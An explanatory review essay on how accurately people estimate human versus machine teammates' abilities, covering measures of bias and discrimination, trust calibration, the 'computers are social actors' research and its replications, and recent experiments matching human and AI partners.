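# Do people judge machine abilities less accurately than human abilities, and what does this mean for trust in human-AI teams?

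## What does it mean to judge a teammate's ability accurately?

People increasingly work with machines whose answers they can accept or overrule. A radiologist reads a scan with a classifier's output beside it, and a programmer checks code that a language model drafted. "Machine" here means any computer program, algorithm, robot or AI system. People seldom know how good the machine is. They see some of its answers, form a belief about how often it is right, and use that belief to decide when to follow it.

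Suppose a person gets 80% of cases right on her own and believes that a machine teammate gets 75%, when it actually gets 85%. If she knows nothing more about a particular case, she will keep her own answer whenever the two conflict. People also judge their human colleagues' abilities imperfectly. Experiments in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have tested whether people judge machines less accurately. The results conflict, partly because "less accurately" can refer to several different errors.

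### Ability and the errors people make about it

A partner's ability is how often it gets a given kind of task right. Perceived ability is what an observer believes that figure to be. Write a for the partner's true score on a set of tasks and e for the observer's estimate of it, and suppose there are n such pairs. Then:

bias = (1/n) × Σ (e − a)

absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |e − a|

Bias is how far the estimates are above or below the truth on average. Absolute error is the average distance between each estimate and the truth, regardless of direction. The estimates can come from one observer who judges a partner on many sets of tasks, or from many observers who each judge the same partner once.

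Suppose an observer watches a human and a machine work through the same 100 tasks. The human gets 70 right, and the observer guesses 66. The machine gets 85 right, and the observer guesses 75. Her error is 66 − 70 = −4 for the human and 75 − 85 = −10 for the machine. She rates the machine nine points above the human, when the true gap is 15 points. Although she rates the machine higher, she underestimates it by two and a half times as much as the human. People can therefore rate machines higher than humans and still underestimate machines more, and an experimenter who does not know the true scores cannot tell whether this has happened.

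Averages can hide errors too. Imagine a machine that gets 95% of mathematics questions right and 55% of art questions, with equally many questions in each topic. An observer puts it at 75% in both. Her average is exact, and she is wrong by 20 points in each topic. Another observer thinks the machine somewhat worse than it is at everything:

| Estimates | Mathematics (true: 95) | Art (true: 55) | Bias | Absolute error |
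|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same in both topics | 75 | 75 | 0 | 20 |
| Too low in both topics | 85 | 45 | −10 | 10 |

The observer who says 75 twice is the better judge when measured by bias, but her absolute error is twice as large as the other observer's. Her belief, unlike the other observer's, would lead someone to accept the machine's answer about a painting as readily as its answer about an equation.

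She lacks discrimination, which is how well an observer tells the tasks a partner will get right from those it will get wrong. One common index takes every pair made up of one task the partner got right and one it got wrong, and measures how often the observer gave the successful task the higher chance of success, counting a tie as half. Blind guessing gives 0.5 and perfect foresight gives 1. With 100 questions in each topic, the observer who expects 75% everywhere scores exactly 0.5. An observer who knew both topic scores, but could not tell one art question from another, would score about 0.77. The observer who says 85% and 45% would score the same, because the index depends only on how she ranks the tasks. To do better, she would have to know which art questions the machine gets wrong.

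### Trust, reliance and the match between trust and ability

A person's belief about a partner's ability does not by itself determine whether she follows that partner. Most later work on trust in machines builds on *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in automatic equipment. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a partner, human or automatic, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as following the partner's answer or handing it the task.

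Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology to connect what people believe about a machine with how they use it. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The sequence can break at any step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because she has no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect what she does. So an experimenter who sees someone ignore a machine cannot conclude from that alone that the person distrusts it, and has even less reason to conclude that the person thinks it inaccurate.

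Trust also depends on more than a track record. Lee and See divide the basis for trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that). Two people can agree that a program gets 85% of cases right and still trust it to different degrees, because one understands its method and the other doesn't. This makes trust hard to score for accuracy, because there is no true value to compare with a rating of, say, five out of seven on a trust questionnaire.

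Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a teammate and the teammate's ability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what automation can do overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which can lead to disuse. Misuse occurred on the ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators showed disuse when they rejected automated controllers, which put the controllers' benefits at risk.

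Lee and See add two refinements that correspond roughly to discrimination. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. Specificity is whether a person's trust depends on the particular function of the automation (functional specificity) or on the moment or situation (temporal specificity), rather than applying to the automation as a whole. If her trust followed her belief, the observer who expects 75% in both mathematics and art would have well-calibrated trust in the machine overall but no functional specificity.

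High trust is not itself a sign of poor calibration. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation and then had them monitor an automatic system for failures. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those with low scores. If trusting people simply stopped looking, they would be expected to catch fewer. Lee and See cautiously suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do.

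### How experiments get at the belief

The most direct method is to ask people to estimate a teammate's score. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a January 2023 experiment in which 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, workers estimated how many questions they and another agent had each got right. The agent was another person for some workers and an AI system for others. Two thirds of the workers then saw the true scores, and all of them could earn a bonus for good estimates of the other agent. The AI answers came from language models that are weak by current standards, which matters for what the workers learned about AI but not for the method. Subtracting the true scores from the estimates gives bias and absolute error, and comparing the four topics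 gives some evidence of discrimination, meaning whether workers could tell where an agent was stronger or weaker. Kelly and colleagues also used the estimates to fit a statistical model that separates a partner's perceived ability from the perceived difficulty of the questions.

A score estimate has two blind spots. Someone who correctly says "nine out of twelve" may have no idea which three answers were wrong, so the number gives no view of discrimination within a set. Nor does a single number reveal how sure she is. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, dealt with the problem of certainty by asking students to spread 100% of probability over all eleven possible scores on a ten-question quiz. They paid for the answers with a scoring rule, a formula under which honest reporting earns the most on average:

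payment in dollars = 1 + 2p − (the sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities)

where p is the probability that the student had placed on the score that actually occurred. Putting 100% on the right score earns $2 and putting 100% on a wrong one earns nothing. A student who splits her bet, with 60% on a score of eight and 40% on seven, earns $1.68 if the score is eight, $1.28 if it is seven and 48 cents otherwise. The method turned up an error that plain estimates would have missed. The ranges in which students placed about 90% of their confidence contained the true score only 73.1% of the time.

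An experimenter can also have people bet on a partner, either by choosing whose answers will decide their pay or by deciding whether to stake money on the partner's next answer. Stakes discourage careless or polite replies. But one bet shows only whether a belief is above or below some threshold. The observer who puts the human at 66 and the machine at 75 will bet on the machine, exactly as she would if she knew the true scores of 70 and 85, so her choice doesn't reveal her ten-point error about the machine. Offering a sure payment that rises step by step until she prefers it to the bet gives a closer estimate of the number she has in mind. She may also bet the other way for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as a dislike of risk or of leaving her pay to a machine.

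Competence ratings ask how capable a partner seems, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. They are quick to collect, and they relate to behaviour. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on advice, concludes that people seek more advice from advisers they see as competent, whether human or AI. The ratings also depend on the task. In one experiment described in the review, participants preferred a human adviser for naming the emotion on a face in a photograph and an AI adviser for addition and subtraction. But competence ratings are weak evidence about accuracy, because there is no way to say how much too high or too low a "six out of seven" is. People may also use the scale differently for each partner, meaning "good for a chatbot" in one case and "good for a colleague" in the other.

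The last common measure is the shift towards advice. The participant gives an answer, sees the partner's answer and may revise her own. For numerical questions, researchers compute:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses that a city has 400,000 inhabitants, is then advised that it has 600,000, and settles on 450,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. This weight measures reliance, which is what matters for the team's result, but it reflects both her belief about the partner and her belief about herself. A confident expert and a nervous beginner can have the same opinion of a machine but move towards its advice by very different amounts. The weight also doesn't show whether she would have asked for advice, which Baines and colleagues treat as a separate outcome from using it.

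If participants shift less towards a machine's advice than towards a human's, they are relying on the machine less. To show that they also judge the machine's ability less accurately, the experimenter must know how good both advisers were and how good participants thought they were.

### How well people judge themselves and each other

Nobody judges human ability perfectly, so we can't hold judgments of machine ability to a perfect standard. The best-documented case is how people judge their own ability. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) pooled 22 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many earlier studies) comparing self-ratings with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For normally distributed scores, this means that when two people are picked at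 random, the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation varies with the skill. It was 0.09 for reading nonverbal signals, 0.15 for memory, 0.22 for medical skills and 0.63 for competence in a language. Zell and Krizan found higher correlations when people rated a specific skill and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored. Intelligence falls near the average. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024), a newer meta-analysis of 115 independent samples with 36,833 people, found a correlation of 0.30 between self-assessed and tested intelligence.

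Vanity may partly explain why people misjudge ability. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review, reports that people generally overrate themselves and that others sometimes predict a person's performance more accurately than that person does.

Teachers are the most studied judges of other people's ability, and they do considerably better than 0.29. *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy* describes an early review of 16 studies by Hoge and Coladarci, which found a correlation of 0.66 between teachers' judgments and pupils' achievement. A later meta-analysis of 75 studies by Südkamp and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate 0.63, which corresponds to a plain correlation of 0.53, with results that ranged from −0.03 to 0.84. Teachers are less accurate when they judge something more general than schoolwork. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016) combined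 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.43 overall, with 0.50 for intelligence and 0.34 for creativity. Teachers usually see their pupils' work for months, and often mark it, so they have much more to go on than a participant who has watched a partner answer a few dozen questions.

All these numbers are correlations across people, so they are harder to compare with the machine experiments than they look. A correlation is high when the judge gets the ranking roughly right, and it stays the same if the judge adds 20 points to every estimate. Patzl and colleagues make this point about sex differences. One study found that women's estimates of their own intelligence fell short by more than six IQ points, but such a shortfall need not change the correlation. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* distinguishes relative accuracy (the ranking) from absolute accuracy (the level).

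The correlations also don't measure discrimination within one person. In the studies behind the figures of 0.66 and 0.63, each teacher gave one judgment per pupil, or the researchers averaged several into one. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* points out that such data cannot show whether a teacher knows which material a given pupil has learned well. A teacher may correctly place a child in the middle of the class without knowing that he understood the text on Roman civilization but not the one on South American climates. Similarly, a person may know a machine's average performance without knowing that it is good at mathematics and poor at art.

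Nickerson argues in *The Projective Way of Knowing* that people infer what someone else knows from what they know themselves, which is one reason their judgments of others are this rough. The habit is sensible, since people in similar circumstances know many of the same things and their own knowledge is always available to them. It fails because people apply it uncritically and so credit others with knowledge they do not have. Psychologists call one form of this failure the curse of knowledge. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* reports four experiments on it, in which participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer.

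The other reason is statistical, and it would apply even to someone with no such habit. Moore and Healy start from the observation that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's. In their model a quiz taker's score is the sum of two parts: S, the average score on the quiz, which depends on how easy it is, and L, her own luck or skill relative to others. Before the quiz she expects an average of m, which is her prior belief. Then she learns her own score, x. She cannot tell how much of x came from an easy quiz and how much from her own L, so she divides the credit. Her best estimate of another person's score is:

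b × m + (1 − b) × x, where b = v(L) / (v(S) + v(L))

The variance v(L) is how much she thinks people differ from one another, and v(S) is how much she thinks quizzes differ in difficulty. If the two are equal, b is one half. If she expected an average of 5 out of 10 and scored 9, she will then guess that others scored 7. If the quiz was easy and the others also averaged 9, she has underestimated them by two points. On a hard quiz, the same reasoning makes her overestimate them. Her logic is sound, because she has combined weak evidence with a prior belief and the result lies between the two. Such estimates are called regressive because they fall back towards what the judge expected.

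Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes at three levels of difficulty and estimated both their own scores and those of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On easy quizzes, the students scored 8.86 on average and estimated 8.64. On hard quizzes, they scored 0.71 and estimated 1.50. Their errors about the other participant were larger. Subtracting the published averages shows that these estimates were about 0.7 points too low on easy quizzes and about 2.2 points too high on hard ones. Both prior beliefs and the students' own scores influenced their estimates of others, as the model requires. Errors in self-estimates did not decline steadily over the 18 rounds, although the students saw the true scores after each one.

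Moore and Healy's theory does not fit the data perfectly. The students expected to score 5.36 beforehand, yet their estimates crossed from too high to too low at around 7. Moore and Healy think this may be because people can tell more easily how they and others did on easy questions. They also say that people are not perfect users of probability theory, and that their predictions only require people to adjust in the right direction, which is a modest requirement. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that estimates will regress whenever they correlate imperfectly with performance, because a partner who is nearly always right leaves much more room for guesses that are too low than too high.

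The observer who guessed 66 for a human with 70 right answers and 75 for a machine with 85 may have judged both partners in the same way. Suppose she expected any partner, human or machine, to get 60, and gave this expectation a weight of 0.4 and the partner's real performance a weight of 0.6. Her estimates would then be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66 for the human and 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 85 = 75 for the machine. In that case, her error about the machine is larger only because the machine performed better. To separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of being good, an experimenter has to compare partners of equal ability. Kelly and colleagues did this by choosing language models whose accuracy in each topic was close to that of the human partners.

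## Do people apply the rules of human interaction to computers?

The observer who pulled both of her estimates towards 60 used the same method for the human and the machine. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about whether people treat the two alike. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford University, reported that experienced computer users apply social rules when they evaluate a computer's performance, such as the rule that praise from someone else is more valid than self-praise. Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) reused the title for a conference paper, and it became the name of the thesis (CASA for short) that people apply the social rules they learned with humans to computers, without reflecting on it.

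Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, extended the thesis to television and other media with the slogan "media equal real life". By then they had 35 studies. In most of them, they repeated an experiment on how people treat each other, but replaced one of the people with a computer or a screen. If they got the same result, they concluded that the social rule applied to machines too.

### Politeness, teamwork and the specialist television

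The best-known of these experiments concerns politeness. People usually evaluate someone more kindly when that person asks for the evaluation than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass had 22 people, all daily computer users, work one at a time with a program that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about Americans, gave a test, marked the answers and then displayed a message praising its own performance. The experimenters had told participants that the program would adapt to what they knew, but everyone received the same facts in the same order. Half of the participants then evaluated the program on the computer they had just used, and the other half answered the same questions on a computer across the room.

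Participants who stayed at the same computer rated it higher on 20 of 22 adjectives than those who moved to a second computer, and their ratings varied less. The adjectives included "accurate" and "competent", so the experiment at least partly measured perceived ability. People were as frank on a paper questionnaire as on the second computer. They were no more polite to a computer with a human voice than to one that used only text.

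Every participant had the same session, so the higher ratings can't reflect a better program. They may not reflect a higher opinion of it either, since people can politely praise a performance they thought mediocre. Reeves and Nass conclude that a computer used to demonstrate a product should not also be used to collect opinions about it. Likewise, in research on perceived ability, if people rate a machine's competence on the machine itself, their ratings will probably be too high.

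An experiment on teamwork gives better evidence about belief, because it also measured what people did. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their importance for survival in a desert. Each student then exchanged comments on every item with a computer and ranked the items again. The computer's ranking reordered the student's own by a fixed rule (an item the student had put second, for example, came fifth), so it differed from every student's ranking by the same amount. Its comments on the items were the same for all students.

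The experimenters varied two things. They told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. They also told half of the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the rest that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer".

Students who shared an evaluation rated the computer's information as more relevant, helpful and insightful (F(1,52) = 8.62, p < 0.01), and they moved their final rankings closer to the computer's (F(1,52) = 10.80, p < 0.001). If the groups were of equal size, these differences are about 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations. The team label had no detectable effect on any measure. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) incorrectly summarises the experiment as showing that people rate a computer more favourably when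 it is labelled a teammate.

That failure is a problem for CASA because team labels do change how people respond to human teammates. Nass and colleagues suggest that labels may work among humans only when they make people feel that they depend on one another. But half of the students with the label shared an evaluation with the computer, and the label had no added effect on them either. The result that did appear may also have a less social explanation, because a student whose evaluation depends on a machine has good reason to take its information seriously. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, so the claim that its effects match those of human teams rests on other researchers' studies, which used different tasks.

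In the third experiment described in *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon's (2000) review of the CASA experiments, some viewers watched news on a television set labelled "News Television", while others watched the same segments on a set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". Viewers of the "specialist" news set thought the news was of higher quality, more informative and more interesting. People often have good reason to defer to a human specialist, because training affects what a person knows, but the label on the set did not change the broadcast.

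Voices can have a similar effect. Gambino and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which participants rated a computer with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. Participants based this distinction on a human stereotype, although a program's voice gives no information about its abilities. Their ratings differed by topic and so resembled discrimination, in the sense of knowing what a partner is good at, but they didn't reflect any such knowledge.

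### Why would people do this if they know it is a computer?

The proposed mechanism is mindlessness, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A familiar situation triggers a habit of thought, and the person stops noticing details that don't fit. For Nass and Moon, these habits are social scripts, the routines people learn for dealing with one another. A computer that uses words, responds to the user and fills a human role such as tutor resembles a person enough to trigger a script. The user then overlooks the evidence that it is not a social being. Nass and Moon explain the television result by a related process Langer described, in which people accept information when they first encounter it and do not reconsider it later.

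Reeves and Nass add an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of the history of *Homo sapiens*, which they put at 200,000 years, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain had no need to check. They say that people can override the response, but only with an effort that is hard to keep up when they are tired or busy. Their experiments show that the response occurs, but do not test this explanation for it.

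Nass and Moon conclude that the results can't be explained by anthropomorphism, such as a belief that the computer has feelings or something like them, or by deliberate social behaviour. Nass's 1992 talk had described the behaviour as anthropomorphism, but by 1996 Reeves and Nass used that word for the mistaken belief that an object is human, which they considered rare. They had chosen experienced users, some of whom wrote their own programs, because such people were the least likely to hold that belief. When they explained the politeness prediction afterwards, every participant denied having been polite to a computer.

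Reeves and Nass argue that people were not simply being polite to the programmer. No participant reported thinking of the programmer, and those who used two computers all assumed that one person had programmed both. If courtesy to that person explained the ratings, moving to the second computer should have made no difference. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the idea directly by giving everyone an identical interaction and telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others with its programmers. Researchers usually cite this work as evidence that people can treat the computer itself as the source.

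Reeves and Nass hold that people cannot report their own social responses, so participants' denials that they were being polite don't count against the thesis. Yet they accept the same people's reports that they weren't thinking of the programmer and weren't pretending. The argument about the two computers is stronger because it relies on what participants assumed about the machines, not on whether they could explain their own ratings.

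Better evidence for mindlessness comes from experiments that vary how much attention people have to spare. In a 2010 experiment by E.-J. Lee, participants liked a computer that flattered them more than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared among participants who had a second task to do at the same time.

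### What does CASA imply for judging ability?

If people apply the same rules to every partner, they will also start from the same prior belief. An observer who expects any partner to get 60% right will rate a human and a machine that each get 80% right at 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 72%.

But people may hold a separate stereotype of machines, as the participants who preferred an AI adviser for arithmetic and a human for reading faces seem to have done. If the observer expects a machine to score 90% at arithmetic, she will estimate the same 80% performance at 84%, but if she expects it to score 40% at reading faces, she will estimate 64%. A machine stereotype can therefore raise or lower her estimate depending on the task, even when the human and the machine perform equally well. CASA predicts no difference between her estimates for the two partners unless some social cue differs between them.

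Even if CASA is right, people could still judge machines less accurately than humans, because a rule can work well for the partners on whom people learned it and badly for others. Take the machine that gets 95% of mathematics questions right and 55% of art questions, and suppose that, in the observer's experience, people who score 95% in mathematics average 75% in art. If she watches a partner do only mathematics, she guesses 75% for art. Her guess is right for a typical human partner but 20 points too high for the machine, although she reasoned in the same way about both. A related error, assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for a machine, could arise in the same way.

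The two views also call for different remedies. Accurate information about how machines perform should weaken a false stereotype about them. It might not weaken a social rule that people apply without noticing, because they would not connect the information with their judgment.

### Does the effect still occur?

The original politeness experiment had only 11 people in each group. At that size, a difference in average ratings is statistically significant by the usual threshold only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Reeves and Nass found the politeness effect again with paper questionnaires and with voices, but those experiments came from the same laboratory.

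Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reports what she calls the first direct replication, which used the original experimenters' scripts and found that participants were no more polite to the computer they had used. She suggests that the effect occurs with emerging technologies and fades as they become ordinary, so systems that now prompt social responses may stop doing so within a generation. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, partly fits this account. It reports no effect among adults aged 18 to 29 but finds one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51.

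If the effect fades within a generation, the evolutionary explanation needs amending, since human brains have not changed since 1996. Familiarity doesn't explain everything either, because the original participants used computers every day and were polite to them anyway. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch also tried a version of the experiment with robots, which few people have at home. Their data did not support the predictions they took from *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), the journal report of the politeness research. A simpler possibility is that the effect was always weaker or more fragile than the first experiments suggested.

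Gambino and colleagues had already proposed a revision in which people still respond to computers mindlessly but follow different scripts. In their view, people who have spent years with computers, phones and voice assistants have developed routines for dealing with them, and apply those routines as automatically as they once applied the scripts for human interaction. They note that fewer than 40% of American households owned a computer in 1997, compared with over 80% in 2016. They also limit CASA to technology that shows enough social cues and seems to be the source of a message rather than only the channel for it, which excludes objects such as a stapler with plastic eyes glued to it.

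The revision is plausible but hard to test. Unless researchers say in advance what the script for a voice assistant contains, they can attribute almost any result to either the human script or the machine script. Gambino and colleagues also allow that participants in the failed experiments may have paid attention, recognised that they were using a machine and deliberately treated it as one. For judgments of ability, the revision brings CASA much closer to the stereotype view. Someone whose routines come from older voice assistants may, without reflecting on it, expect too little from a newer system.

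### Comparing human and machine partners directly

Most of the classic CASA experiments compare one way of using a computer with another. They can show that a social rule affects how people respond to machines, but not whether the effect is as strong as it is with humans. Some early studies that compared responses to computers and humans found a difference. *Social Computing* cites Shechtman and Horowitz, who found in 2003 that people show significantly more relational behaviour when the other party is clearly human.

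*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) reviews 162 studies that compare human partners with artificial agents such as chatbots, virtual characters and robots. The meta-analysis pools 468 effect sizes from 146 of these studies. Every study had to give the human and artificial partners the same role and the same performance. In one study, for example, participants gave an impromptu speech and then heard feedback from either a robot or a human following the same script.

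The participants rated the agents as less competent than humans. The pooled difference was g = −0.457 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to −0.30), based on 31 effect sizes from 23 studies. Hedges' g is a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. If ratings of humans and agents follow normal curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an agent about 63% of the time. About 78% of the variance in the effect sizes came from real differences between studies rather than from sampling error.

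This is evidence against the strict form of the media equation, in which people treat a computer the same as a human who behaves the same way. It is weaker evidence about accuracy. If two partners perform equally well and people use the rating scale the same way for both, unequal ratings mean that people are misjudging at least one of them, but they could be underrating the agent or overrating the human. Competence scales also include questions about general intelligence, and an agent that matches a human on one scripted task may well be less capable outside it.

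The gap in perceived competence was medium to large when the agent and the human looked different, and not statistically significant when their appearances matched. The difference between these two sets of studies was significant (F = 12.49, p = 0.002). The gap was also larger for physical agents than for virtual ones, and larger face to face than through a computer. Zhou and colleagues tested each of these factors separately, so they could not separate their effects. For example, a robot across a table is physical, is present in the room and looks unlike a person.

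The result for matched appearances counts against a general belief that machines are incompetent, because participants in those studies still thought one partner was a machine. But a stereotype that varies by task could have raised ratings in some studies and lowered them in others, leaving little average difference. There may also be a real gap that was not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues allowed appearances to differ because experimenters often use looks and voice to make a partner's identity believable, so some participants with a matched partner may not have been fully convinced that it was a machine.

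None of the studies used generative AI. Most relied on simple rules, older machine learning or a hidden human operator, so the size of the gap they found reflects older technology. Newer results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues mention an experiment in which people preferred a language model's legal advice to a lawyer's, even though they could tell the two apart. In another experiment they mention, people valued emotional support less once they learned that an AI had written it.

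Lower competence ratings did not go with lower reliance. For behavioural trust, such as taking a risk on a partner or relying on it under uncertainty, the pooled difference between agents and humans was −0.020 across 18 studies, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.12. For a broader category that included taking a partner's advice, the difference was −0.004 across 22 studies. Self-reported trust was slightly lower for agents, at −0.109, but the evidence was too weak to decide whether a small difference exists. The competence and reliance results come from partly different studies, so the people who thought less of the machine may not be the people who relied on it just as much.

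## Do people learn a machine's ability less accurately than a person's?

Machines received lower competence ratings in the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, but those ratings don't show how accurately people judge them. A better test is to show people a record of a human or machine partner's results, then ask them to estimate the partner's ability or bet on it. The few experiments of this kind find little or no difference between human and machine partners in how well people learn average performance, but larger differences in how well they learn which tasks a partner will get wrong.

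### Trivia partners with the same scores

The trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They chose the five best and five worst scorers from a 34-person pilot study as human partners and matched the AI partners to them. The strong partners, human and AI, averaged about 9.3 correct answers out of 12, and the weak ones about 5.3. Each worker judged the same partner throughout.

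A third of the workers never saw true scores, so their estimates reflect their prior beliefs. On average, they rated another person 0.8 points higher than themselves and an AI system 3.0 points higher.

The workers who saw the true scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, feedback had removed most of the gap between their ratings of AIs and equally able humans, but they still rated the strong AI about 0.6 points higher and the weak AI about 0.2 points higher. Each average comes from about 34 people, and Kelly and colleagues give no margin of error for either gap.

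A higher estimate can be more or less accurate than a lower one. If workers put the strong human at 8.3 and the strong AI at 8.9, when both truly scored 9.3, their estimate for the AI would be closer. If they put the human at 9.5 and the AI at 10.1, their estimate for the AI would be further off, even though the gap between the two estimates is still 0.6. Kelly and colleagues report that estimates did not fully converge on the true scores, but they don't report absolute error for each kind of partner.

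### One ability or several?

To find out what workers believed about their partners, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam. Each partner has an ability a, each set of questions has a difficulty d, and performance depends on the difference:

θ = a − d

The model converts θ into a chance of success, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The model then turns this chance into a score between 0 and 12, with some random noise.

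The model gives actual abilities and difficulties when it is fitted to true scores. When it is fitted to a worker's estimates of her partner's scores, it gives the ability she believes the partner has and how difficult she thinks each set is for that partner. A worker who guesses that her partner got five questions right may think that the partner is weak or that the set was hard. The model can distinguish these beliefs only by using her estimates for many sets.

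Kelly and colleagues compared two versions of the model, one in which workers credit a partner with a single ability and one in which they credit it with a separate ability for each of four topics. They fitted both versions to the earlier sets and tested them on each worker's last four. The four-ability version predicted workers' estimates better for both human and AI partners. For AI partners, it typically gave the worker's actual estimate a probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a random guess among the 13 possible scores. Workers had therefore noticed that their partners were better at some topics than others.

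But workers expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more strongly correlated than a human's. The difference was significant, although the true correlations were similar for both. This expectation led to errors in their estimates of the weak AI, which correctly answered 29% of questions about art, 31% about cities, 52% about video games and 63% about mathematics. In the first round, workers estimated similar scores for art, cities and video games. They then lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, although they had already underestimated the AI in mathematics and video games.

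By the last round, workers' average estimates varied less between topics than the true scores did, particularly for AI partners. Workers had a poorer idea of where an AI was strong or weak than of where an equally able human was, which was the clearest disadvantage for machines in the experiment.

Workers had only four sets of questions per topic to learn from. If a partner has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, its score will vary by about 1.6 points between sets of 12 questions through luck alone, so even an ideal learner would have remained unsure about each topic. That applies equally to human and AI partners, so it can't explain the difference between them. The difference might come from how Kelly and colleagues built the AI partners. They chose a language model for each topic separately, so what workers saw as one AI system was actually several models. A single system's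 abilities may be more closely related across topics.

By a rough calculation from the fitted model, workers overestimated a strong AI about twice as much as a strong human on questions about cities. They placed the human 0.79 units of ability above themselves and the AI 1.72 units above. For a typical worker, Kelly and colleagues translate these differences into chances of success 16 and 27 percentage points higher than her own. She would give herself a chance of about 66%, so she would give the human about 82% and the AI about 93%. Both actually got about 71% right, so she would overestimate the human by about 11 points and the AI by about 22.

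In mathematics, the differences in ability were almost the same as in the other topic (0.75 and 1.69), but the partners' true scores were about 90%. By the same arithmetic, workers underestimated the human by about nine points and overestimated the AI by only about three. Their higher estimate for the AI was therefore more accurate than their estimate for the human in mathematics, but less accurate in the other topic. These figures are only a rough guide, because the calculation applies one typical self-rating to all topics and includes estimates that workers made before they had seen much of their partner.

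Workers also based their estimates of a partner's performance on their own more when the partner was human than when it was an AI. Among workers who received no feedback, those who thought they had done badly on a set of questions also gave a human partner a lower estimate, but they gave an AI similar scores however well they thought they had done. When judging an AI, they therefore relied more on a general expectation about AI and less on their own experience of the questions.

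### Bets on people and algorithms

In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) had 25 people bet on forecasters while in a brain scanner. Each forecaster predicted whether an imaginary financial asset would rise or fall. The participant bet for or against the forecaster before seeing the prediction, and won or lost $1. Each participant made 88 bets on four people, shown as faces, and 88 on four algorithms, shown as abstract images. Every forecaster had a fixed chance of being right, between 30% and 70%, and the people and algorithms differed only in their images.

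Participants bet more often on forecasters who had recently been right. The results of a forecaster's last five predictions influenced these bets to a similar degree whether the forecaster was a person or an algorithm (t(24) < 1). When Boorman and colleagues fitted a model with separate rates for learning about people and about algorithms, both rates averaged 0.06. The brain scans also showed no region where activity related to a forecaster's estimated ability differed significantly between people and algorithms. With only 25 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

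Participants' judgments of people and algorithms did differ when the researchers separated forecasts that the participant probably agreed with from those she probably disagreed with. Participants had their own views about the asset because in some rounds they bet on its movements directly. They gave a person more credit for a correct forecast if they had agreed with it, but made no such distinction for algorithms. Each forecaster's chance of being right was fixed, so an ideal learner would have ignored her own opinion and counted only correct and incorrect forecasts. In this respect, participants judged the algorithms' successes more sensibly than the people's.

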